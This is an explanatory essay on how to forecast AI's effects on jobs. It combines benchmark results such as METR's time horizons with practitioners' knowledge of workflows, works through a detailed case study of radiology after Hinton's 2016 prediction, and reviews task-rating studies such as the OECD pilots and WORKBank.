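# Combining AI Capability Forecasts with Practitioners' Knowledge of Their Work

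## Why a forecast of AI's effects needs two kinds of knowledge

A forecast of AI's effects on work predicts how much AI systems will change a job, how soon, and how that will affect output, employment or safety. Making one takes two kinds of knowledge, and hardly anyone has both in depth. AI specialists, who build, test or study AI systems, know what the systems can do and how fast they have improved. Practitioners do the job for a living, so they know how its steps depend on each other, where it tends to go wrong, and what a client or a court will accept.

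A job does not change as soon as a model passes a test, partly because workplaces have their own standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested leading models against its own. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave the models tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the output as they would grade a colleague's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a person had handed it in. Newer models have not changed this. Hong, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.1 does usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped that small task from the test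 and now partly automates it.

Even if an AI passes a test without errors, the result covers only one task, and most jobs involve many. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* lists questions that job-loss forecasts tend to skip, including whether the task can be separated from the rest of the job, what keeps a person involved, and whether new tasks appear. Its leading example is Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would soon read scans better than radiologists, which gave hospitals little basis for estimating how many radiologists they would need.

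### Capability, deployment and wider effect

People also use "forecast" for quite different predictions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages. A capability exists once an AI system first has it, probably inside the company that developed the system. Deployment comes when companies have built the capability into widely used products or working routines. The wider effect begins when AI measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security on a large scale.

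Two forecasters can seem to contradict each other and both be right if one is predicting an AI capability and the other its wider effect. Sarma and colleagues imagine a computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at human level) by 2030, and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045.

Each stage needs different evidence. Tests of AI systems are direct evidence only of capability. To assess deployment, a forecaster needs to know how many firms have gone beyond a pilot project, how many of their employees use the tools, and for which tasks. Wages, job losses and productivity statistics are evidence of the wider effect. Anyone who uses a test score to forecast deployment or the wider effect has to add assumptions about the workplace, which practitioners' knowledge can inform.

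How long the gaps between stages last is in dispute. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. On the other side, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and very capable systems might help with their own deployment. The two figures measure different things, since opening an account is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory. Sarma and colleagues do not assume that the old gaps will hold for AI, and they rate forecasts of economic impact among the least robust signals in the field. (Their review is a synthesis of other people's work. Language models drafted most of the text, and the four researchers checked and revised it.)

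### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do under stated conditions: which tools it has, how much time it gets, and who or what scores its answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare systems.

Benchmarks become less useful over time. MMLU, a set of questions on 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, so the benchmark no longer distinguished between them. Some models may also have been trained on the questions. Sarma and colleagues report that when researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57% of the time.

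The evaluation nonprofit METR uses a measure that is easier to relate to work. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system on each task, normally six times, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

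P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean an AI can do a day's work. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can score them. The human times come from people with little background on each task, so they are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who has known the project for years might finish the same task much sooner.

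An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, it would succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of tasks. Its failures therefore cluster in particular tasks, and a forecaster has to find out whether a given job includes many such tasks.

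Time horizons have grown a lot since GPT-5. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have horizons of about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. METR has also added more open-ended tasks, and the results on those are different. One required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

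### What practitioners know

A workflow is the ordered steps, handovers and checks by which a piece of work gets done. Forecasters often start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, which is convenient because it covers the whole economy in one format. But O\*NET does not record the order in which people do those tasks, so it cannot show which task has to wait for which.

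Some of what practitioners know is not in any database. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was recognising a face, which people do at once but cannot explain. Tacit knowledge is skill that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The Epoch test probably includes an example. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and produced a cluttered chart with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The designer could probably have stated some of her rules, but it is doubtful that she could have stated them all. Drawing out such knowledge takes special interview techniques.

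Practitioners also run into institutional constraints, which are the laws, liability rules, payment systems, contracts and customs that limit how anyone may do the work. Suppose a building code requires a licensed engineer to sign every design. If she spends an hour reading each design before she signs it, that hour stays in the workflow however good the AI's drawings become. The legislature could remove the requirement by changing the code, but no capability evaluation will show when that might happen.

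### A ten-hour job

A hypothetical example shows how much these details matter. A job takes a person 10 hours. An AI system can do 6 hours of that work ten times faster, in 0.6 hours, while the other 4 hours are unchanged. The job now takes 4.6 hours, a 2.2-fold speed-up. If someone has to spend an hour checking the AI's output, the job takes 5.6 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.8-fold.

The general formula is

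speed-up = (H + A) / (H + A/s + c)

where *H* is the hours that stay with the person, *A* the hours' work that the AI takes over, *s* the factor by which the AI is faster, and *c* the hours of checking. Without the checking term this is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster processor helps a program that only partly uses it. As *s* grows, A/s shrinks towards zero. The speed-up without checking can therefore never reach 10 / 4, or 2.5-fold, even if the AI answers instantly. With an hour of checking the limit is 2-fold. The 4 human hours are the bottleneck, the part that limits the whole workflow when the rest gets faster.

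Replacing an AI system that is ten times faster than a person with one that is a hundred times faster therefore raises the overall speed-up only from 2.2-fold to just under 2.5-fold. Letting the old system take over one more of the hours worked by people raises it to 2.7-fold. For this job, it is more useful to know which hours the AI can take over, and we can't learn that by measuring its speed.

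A forecast also has to account for reliability. If a task has five steps, the AI gets each one right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all five right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To get the whole task right 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 98% of the time. Independence is a strong assumption. If one misunderstanding at the start causes all the errors, the steps fail together and the overall success rate could be as high as 90%. A person catching mistakes between steps raises the rate further, but checking takes time.

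Where those checks fall depends on the order of the steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps in a row, the data scientist checks only the draft report. The economists call such a run of steps a chain. A chain needs only one check however long it is, but a longer chain has more places to go wrong.

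Suppose the AI's share of the ten-hour job consists of three equal steps, each 90% reliable. A check takes a person an hour and catches every failure, after which the AI repeats the work and the person checks again. If human work separates the three steps, each needs its own check, and the job takes 8 hours on average, which is 1.25 times as fast as without AI. If the steps follow one another, one check can cover all three. They all succeed together only 73% of the time, but the job still takes only about 6.2 hours on average, which is 1.6 times as fast. The difference comes from the order of the work, since the AI system and the list of tasks are the same in both cases.

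There is some evidence that real workplaces behave like this. Demirer and colleagues combined O\*NET tasks with people's ratings of what AI could do and records of what users have Claude, Anthropic's AI model, do. O\*NET does not give the order of tasks, so they used a business-process catalogue in which working groups from member organisations had listed activities in the order practitioners perform them. The catalogue does not cover every occupation, so they also had a language model put O\*NET's tasks in order. In both datasets, the steps that AI performs are adjacent far more often than they would be by chance. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, those in which these steps are scattered use AI for fewer of them. These findings are correlations, and the O\*NET results depend on the language model's ordering, although it agreed fairly well with sequences that practitioners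 had documented.

### The opposite error

A forecaster who listens only to practitioners can underestimate AI's effects. The example above assumes a fixed workflow, but a firm can change how it organizes the work. Suppose 2 of the 4 human hours are meetings in which one department hands the work to another, and the firm gives the whole job to one person instead. The total, including checking, falls to 3.6 hours, a 2.8-fold speed-up that exceeds the supposed limit of 2.5. Similarly, factories gained little from electrification when owners only replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor, and much more once they rearranged the floor around small motors on each machine.

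Redesign also makes the timing of AI's effects hard to predict. In the model that Demirer and colleagues propose, better AI may bring a firm almost no benefit for a while, because the cheapest way to organise the work stays the same. Once AI's reliability passes some threshold, it becomes worthwhile to have AI do a longer chain of steps, and the firm hands over several at once. These can include steps that a person would do better if each were considered separately, because keeping a person in the middle of the chain would require an extra check. A practitioner who said every year that AI had changed little in her office could therefore be right for several years and then badly wrong.

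Practitioners may also misjudge the AI, since most know it from the version they last tried. In February, an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. By October, Epoch had begun handing charts over to AI, which a colleague still relying on the February result would have missed. People whose income depends on the work also have a motive to think it is hard for AI, while some who enjoy the tools have a motive to think it is easy. It seems best to treat practitioners' accounts of their workflow as good evidence and their judgments of what AI can do as less reliable, especially about what it will do in two years.

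### Where practitioners can enter a forecast

Practitioners can take part at several points, and each draws on a different piece of what they know:

- They choose or write the tasks for a capability evaluation, so that it resembles the work.
- They rate tasks from a description, for instance by how much AI could help with each.
- They grade what the AI produces, usually without knowing whether a person or a machine made it.
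- They do the work themselves in an experiment, with and without AI or with different AI systems.
- They estimate probabilities of future events.
- They describe the constraints: who must sign, who pays, what happens after a mistake.

An experiment can measure AI's effects where a rating gives only an opinion, but it takes days of skilled people's time instead of a few minutes, and its results cover only the tasks and AI systems tested. Such experiments usually measure uplift, the improvement in a person's results from using AI compared with working without it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), a recent pilot, instead compared two AI systems. Participants had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the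 others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because this figure includes the time people spent reading and checking, it is closer to what would happen in deployment than a test of the AI alone. However, it covers only one task, which METR chose and fixed beforehand.

To estimate probabilities, researchers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical judgements. The best-known form is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. A facilitator puts the same questions to each panel member separately and asks for reasons along with the numbers. The facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, typically the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, together with the arguments of those who gave the highest and lowest estimates. Members revise their estimates or keep them, and the process repeats until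 the answers settle or a set number of rounds has passed. Anonymity is meant to keep members from deferring to the most senior person or sticking to a number out of pride.

The method suits a panel that includes both AI specialists and practitioners. Suppose the question is what share of a firm's insurance claims an AI system will settle without correction by the end of next year. An AI specialist answers 80%, citing test results on similar documents. A claims handler answers 30%, because half the facts in her office are given by telephone and never added to the file. After the first round, they read each other's reasons, and both have grounds to revise their estimates. On a panel of AI specialists alone, nobody would have mentioned the facts missing from the files. The panel might well have converged on 80% by the third round, and that agreement would have made the estimate seem more reliable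 than it was.

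## Radiology: a forecast made from image reading alone

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays and CT and MRI scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from examples, would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic quotes him adding that it might take ten years, but that there were already plenty of radiologists. The ten years ended in November 2026, and the United States has more radiologists than when he spoke.

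### The prediction and its evidence

Hinton's reason was that a neural network can get far more experience than a person, according to *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, a forum post that paraphrases him slightly. Neural networks had recently become much better at recognising images. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, found the argument compelling at the time and recalls that nobody on stage objected. The technical claim soon gained support from CheXNet, a 2017 model that learned from more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, as Mousa describes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

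Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the reading of images from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the first, but the advice made sense only under conditions that can't be judged from results in image recognition. Reading had to be most of the job, hospitals had to be free to use software in place of a doctor, and the number of scans could not grow much.

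In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, as Lohr (2025) reports in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student with a medical degree, who didn't much like people and had taken a post in which he only interpreted scans. So Hinton did know a practitioner, but only one, and the man's job was unusual. Hinton now expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he said he didn't know for sure whether there would be fewer radiologists.

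### The rest of the job

A radiologist's work on a scan starts when another doctor orders it. The radiologist chooses the protocol (which images the scanner should take, and how), and a technologist runs the machine. The radiologist then checks the patient's history, compares the new images with earlier ones, writes a report and discusses it with the doctors who will act on it. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* describes most of this sequence. Some radiologists also perform procedures, such as guiding a catheter with live images.

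*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) estimates how long each part of a radiologist's work takes. Langlotz is a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, so he knows both the work and the technology. He averaged two studies in which observers timed radiologists at work. One followed 14 radiologists at three Canadian hospitals, and the other followed a trainee specialist in brain imaging.

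| Activity | Share of working time |
|---|---|
| Performing and interpreting studies | 66.7% |
| Choosing protocols | 5.5% |
| Talking with technologists and nurses | 3.9% |
| Talking with other radiologists | 3.7% |
| Talking with the patients' doctors | 3.3% |
| Answering questions about orders | 0.7% |
| Talking with patients | 0.2% |
| Other work | 6.8% |
| Personal time | 9.1% |

The top row includes hands-on procedures. Mousa gives a much lower figure, 36%, for image interpretation alone, apparently from the same Canadian study. By the speed-up formula, software that read images instantly would make a radiologist at most 1.6 times as fast if reading takes 36% of the time, and at most 3 times as fast if it takes two thirds. Observations of about fifteen people are weak evidence for choosing between those numbers.

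The radiologists in the timing studies spent about a minute of an eight-hour day talking with patients, which weakens the popular defence that the profession depends on human contact. In *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Texas radiologist says that a computer can't hold a crying patient's hand. That is a fair point about her own work, because she performs procedures. But Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, read 150 to 200 studies in each night shift for a decade, which is close to the job Hinton had in mind. The other steps aren't safe from AI either. Langlotz cites a study in which software could have chosen the protocol for 69% of scans with 95% accuracy.

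### Clearance for narrow uses

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology. Most detect one finding in one type of image, such as lung nodules in a chest CT. Mousa reports that about 60% of the products are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. A hospital with a pneumonia detector that scores very well on tests still needs somebody to check the same X-ray for a broken rib or a tumour, so the detector saves very little labour.

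Detection software may even add reading time. In *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, researchers timed radiologists and found that each extra mark the software put on a mammogram was associated with about 4% more reading time. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz similarly complains that newer detection tools require radiologists to track down every detection and work out which ones are false.

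Software that works without a doctor has to meet a higher standard. The maker of an assistive tool only has to show that it performs as well as products already on the market. The maker of an autonomous tool must also show that it will reject any image it can't read reliably. IDx-DR, one of the few tools to meet this standard, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It is limited to adults who haven't already been diagnosed with that damage, and to photographs of a set quality.

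FDA clearances are becoming broader. In September 2026 the agency cleared software that finds several kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026). The software is based on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Aidoc and Harrison.ai have also received the FDA's breakthrough designation for software that drafts radiology reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026; Harrison.ai announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sale.

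### Liability and payment

Even if software could read every image, someone would still have to pay for its mistakes. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one software fault could harm many patients at once. Mousa writes that insurance contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. The insurer Berkley has a clause titled "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital could therefore switch to software that makes fewer mistakes than its radiologists and still lose money, because it would pay for the remaining mistakes itself. Contracts with manufacturers can solve this. The maker of IDx-DR, for example, accepts liability if clinics use the product exactly as its label prescribes.

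According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Medicare and Medicaid, the big US public health insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that removed the radiologist to save the cost of the reading would also lose the payment for it.

Payment rules can also spread a tool that doesn't work. From 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used computer-aided detection, an older type of software that marks suspicious spots. By 2010 radiologists used it for about 74% of American mammograms. But in an analysis of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the seven clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. The early trials had looked good, so a forecaster who trusted them would have correctly predicted wide use but overestimated the benefit to patients.

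### Performance at new hospitals

AI that does well on images from one hospital can do much worse on images from another. Mousa cites drops of up to 20 percentage points, which occur partly because hospitals use different scanners and record data differently. Among the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital. One radiologist told her about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. A test score therefore applies mainly to the hospitals that supplied the images, and each new hospital has to check the software on its own patients before it can cut anyone's hours.

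Doctors' reactions to the software matter too, and a test of the software alone cannot show them. In a 2004 experiment, breast specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group without prompts found 68%. Many in the first group seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

### More scans

The number of radiologists a country needs depends on how many scans there are and how long each one takes. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose 60%, partly because doctors order more scans when results come in time to be useful.

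Hinton now gives this as the first reason his forecast failed. It is hard to say how much of the growth comes from cheaper reading, since the American population has also aged and more people have health insurance. The cause makes little difference to the employment forecast. If radiologists work 1.5 times as fast and the number of scans grows by half, hospitals need as many radiologists as before.

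### Jobs and pay

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their caseload grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. In May 2026, 7,469 positions were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. The Mayo Clinic has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

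The shortages in radiology include staff other than radiologists. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, report that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists, the people who run the scanners. This shortage is evidence of strong demand for scans, and it suggests that running the scanners might be the next bottleneck if AI makes reading much faster.

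### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence that AI can save radiologists' time comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

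The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay (2026). That is roughly 82 women against 93. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI support was worse than double reading by more than a set margin, and found that it was not. Several headlines reported a 12% cut in interval cancers, but chance could easily produce a gap of 11 cases.

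Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, and radiologists did 44% less screen reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Epocrates reports that screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women both with and without AI, so finding more cancers did not lead to more false alarms.

The 44% saving does not carry over to other countries, however. Nearly all of it comes from dropping the second reader, which could save at most 50% of readings. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the same arrangement would save no readings. To save work there, AI would have to read some mammograms without a radiologist.

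European regulators now allow software to read some images without a radiologist. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received EU certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms by itself, while at least one radiologist reads all the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara says that about 97% of screening images are normal, as The Next Web reports in *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, but the share that the software can safely call "clearly normal" will be smaller. Vara (2026) says that more than half of Germany's breast-screening programme already runs on its products. Autonomous reading could therefore spread there quickly. The EU had already cleared ChestLink to read chest X-rays without a radiologist in 2022, according to The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing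 AI is cleared in the EU*.

### Wrong about the job, or only early?

Some hospital managers think Hinton was right but too early. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that the system could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulation allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready*. Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic, as AuntMinnie reports in *ARRS: Radiology chief fires back*. Both have a stake in the question, Katz as an employer of radiologists and Brunner as a member of the profession, so neither opinion is strong evidence.

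Test results for general-purpose models are incomplete. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five leading models on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Models have improved too much since September 2025, when the test was done, for that score to describe current ones. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), ten models given hospital patients' records and scans all scored higher than the diagnoses made on the wards. But the models also received the radiologists' reports, so the study tested diagnosis with a radiologist's help. Other AI models scored the diagnoses, and the researchers calibrated this scoring against panels of experts.

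Langlotz's own forecast is a better guide to the next few years than either man's opinion. He listed the ways AI could affect each of a radiologist's tasks, estimated the time saved, and multiplied the effects. His central estimate is that the same work will take 33% fewer hours in five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. Most of the saving comes from having AI draft reports and clear normal X-rays and mammograms. Detection tools, which did so well on benchmarks, contribute little. Many of the inputs rest on his judgement because nobody has measured them.

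Langlotz expects growth in scans to more than offset the savings, but by his numbers it would fall slightly short at the past decade's pace. With 33% fewer hours per scan, the number of scans has to grow by 49% in five years to keep total hours level. CT and similar scans nearly doubled in the past decade, which is about 41% per five years. At that pace, total hours would fall by about 5%. This would ease the shortage without putting many radiologists out of work, and Langlotz thinks his estimate of the savings is at the high end because not every hospital will adopt every tool. At the top of his range of savings, though, total hours would fall by more than a quarter.

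Calling Hinton's forecast early seems fair for image reading. Better models can fix narrow scope and poor performance at new hospitals, and Vara's certification shows that regulators are willing to act. It is a weaker defense of his employment forecast, because he left out demand for scans and the rest of a radiologist's job, and changing the date would not fix that. The number of radiologists may still fall, but forecasting that requires an estimate of how many scans people will want, which no image test provides. His advice would also have worsened the current shortage. American radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, they would now be missing four or five graduating classes.

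### What radiologists expected

Matthew Callstrom, who chairs radiology at the Mayo Clinic, told Lohr that he and his colleagues had not believed the prediction: "We knew how hard it is and all that is involved." They were right, but he said this nine years after the prediction, when the outcome was known.

Predictions published at the time are better evidence, and they are mixed. In December 2016, the radiologist Saurabh Jha and the cardiologist Eric Topol published *Adapting to Artificial Intelligence* in the journal JAMA. They expected AI to extract much of the information from images, and suggested that radiologists and pathologists merge into one profession of "information specialists" who would manage that information. They were closer than Hinton on jobs, but the merger hasn't happened and radiologists still read the scans. Medical training alone did not prevent Hinton's mistake. That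 same year, the physicians Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel predicted in the New England Journal of Medicine that machine learning would displace much of radiologists' work.

Gans and his co-authors, all economists, made a rather good forecast. For their book *Prediction Machines*, they looked into what radiologists do and named five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overruling the machine when a person has information it lacks. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles.

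## The OECD pilots and WORKBank: rating job tasks from descriptions

It took ten years of employment figures and timing studies to work out what Hinton's forecast had missed about one profession. O\*NET lists 923 occupations, too many to study each one that closely. To cover the whole economy, researchers usually have someone read a short description of a job or task and judge whether AI could do it. This is quick and cheap, but the rater has only the description and what they already know about the job, which is often very little.

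### Early ratings of jobs and tasks

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, using O\*NET's descriptions. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to label the remaining occupations, and estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. The raters understood machine learning, but the procedure did not require them to have done any of the jobs or to ask anyone who had. The Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work* cites an estimate of 9% from researchers at the University of Mannheim. Much of the gap arises because the Mannheim researchers looked at the tasks of individual workers rather than whole occupations, and most jobs include some tasks that are hard to automate.

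In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) also rated tasks, counting a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. Their human raters had experience reviewing model outputs for OpenAI, and GPT-4 rated the same tasks separately. The human raters therefore knew the models well but knew the jobs mostly from O\*NET, while GPT-4 had only text about both. The study estimated that AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers.

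The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the UN's labour agency, compares both sets of exposure ratings with wages, and the results are nearly opposite. Frey and Osborne's scores are higher for badly paid occupations (a correlation of −0.56), while those of Eloundou and colleagues are higher for well-paid ones (0.42). The 2013 raters had assumed that AI would remain unable to do most creative, social and non-routine mental work. This was a mistake about what AI could do, and practitioners would probably have made it too.

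### The OECD pilots

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tried more detailed descriptions of tasks. Its AI and the Future of Skills project took 13 tasks from practical tests used to certify workers in Germany and the United States. The tasks covered six occupations: nurse, cosmetologist, dental assistant, office assistant, product designer and metalworker. One task was to move a paralysed patient, and another was to design a container lid.

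Kalamova describes the procedure in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*. In July 2022, 12 computer scientists had a week to fill in an online survey. For each task, they rated their confidence that AI could carry it out as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then ticked the subtasks that AI could do alone. They could count techniques that existed only in research, and could assume "reasonable advance preparation" to adapt them. A week later, they discussed the results online for three hours with two psychologists who study work. The raters included no nurses, cosmetologists or metalworkers.

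Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92% across the tasks. Kalamova reports a consensus on nine of the 13, four that AI could do and five that it couldn't, but she counted a consensus whenever at least seven of the 12 raters were on the same side. Some raters were much more optimistic than others, with one averaging 30% across all the tasks and another 73%. The scale may have added to these differences, because it mixed capability with confidence. A rater who was sure that AI could do half of a task and a rater who had no idea could both reasonably choose 50%.

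Many of the raters' complaints were about the task descriptions. One called for a 3D computer model of a part, with no indication of whether the part was a cup or a car. Another, for a chemical wave, left out the client's hair type, which affects how long the product stays on. Some raters looked up nursing and cosmetic procedures online. They also had to guess whether to imagine a general-purpose robot or an expensive machine built for that one task, and whether it would work in a tidy factory or somebody's home.

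Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher scores. The raters' confidence in AI was 35% for a manicure, which was described briefly, and 19% for the chemical wave, which came with detailed instructions. The manicure may just be easier. But if short descriptions make work look simple, the problem is worse for studies that use O\*NET, which usually describes a task in one sentence.

The OECD had planned to use a version of the Delphi method, in which the specialists would revise their ratings after discussing them. Baret, Révai and colleagues report that the specialists often said in meetings how they would change a rating, but never went back to the survey to do it. The published scores therefore largely reflect the specialists' first impressions.

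In September 2022 the OECD tried asking about capabilities instead, using nine of the tasks. For each task it picked the most relevant capabilities from a list of 18 by the consultancy McKinsey, such as fine motor skills and logical reasoning. The specialists rated, from 1 to 3, the level AI had reached in each capability and the level a person would need for the task. A task's score was the share of its capabilities in which AI had reached the level a person would need. If AI had done so in four out of five, the task scored 80%, even if the fifth was dexterity and the task couldn't be done without it.

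The specialists found these scales confusing too. The list gave web crawl results as an example of generating language, although that is closer to search. Nobody was sure what "human-level" meant. Many answered "don't know", and some set a higher standard for people than for machines when a task involved dealing with a client.

Elliott acknowledges in *Project goals, constraints and next steps* that the AI specialists sometimes didn't know the occupational tasks, so they had trouble anticipating what usually goes wrong. They did much better with precise questions. Their ratings of AI on science questions from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds, closely matched the results of GPT-3.5, a model released just as they finished. That suggests their trouble with the job tasks came more from not knowing the jobs than from misjudging AI. Some of them proposed pairing an AI specialist with someone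 from the field to redesign tasks, which seems the obvious remedy. For the second pilot, though, the OECD supplied videos and a revised job analysis.

After that the OECD moved away from rating job tasks. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* says there are too many tasks to track, and each one mixes several capabilities. The OECD now uses nine scales with five levels each, for capabilities such as language, vision and social interaction. Computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts built the scales, using test results where they existed and judgement elsewhere. In 2026 the OECD compared AI's levels on these scales with the levels each occupation requires. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that AI comes closest to the requirements of office and administrative work, followed by production, food preparation and serving,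 and sales. The OECD presents this as a measure of potential exposure, not a forecast of job losses.

Capability scales are easier to keep up to date than thousands of task ratings. But they contain even less information about a workflow than the test tasks did, and practitioners still had no part in making them.

### WORKBank

Researchers at Stanford did include practitioners. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) built a database called WORKBank from the answers of 52 AI specialists and 1,500 workers in 104 occupations. It covers 844 O\*NET tasks that people can do on a computer. They recruited the workers through LinkedIn and two websites for paid online work between January and May 2025.

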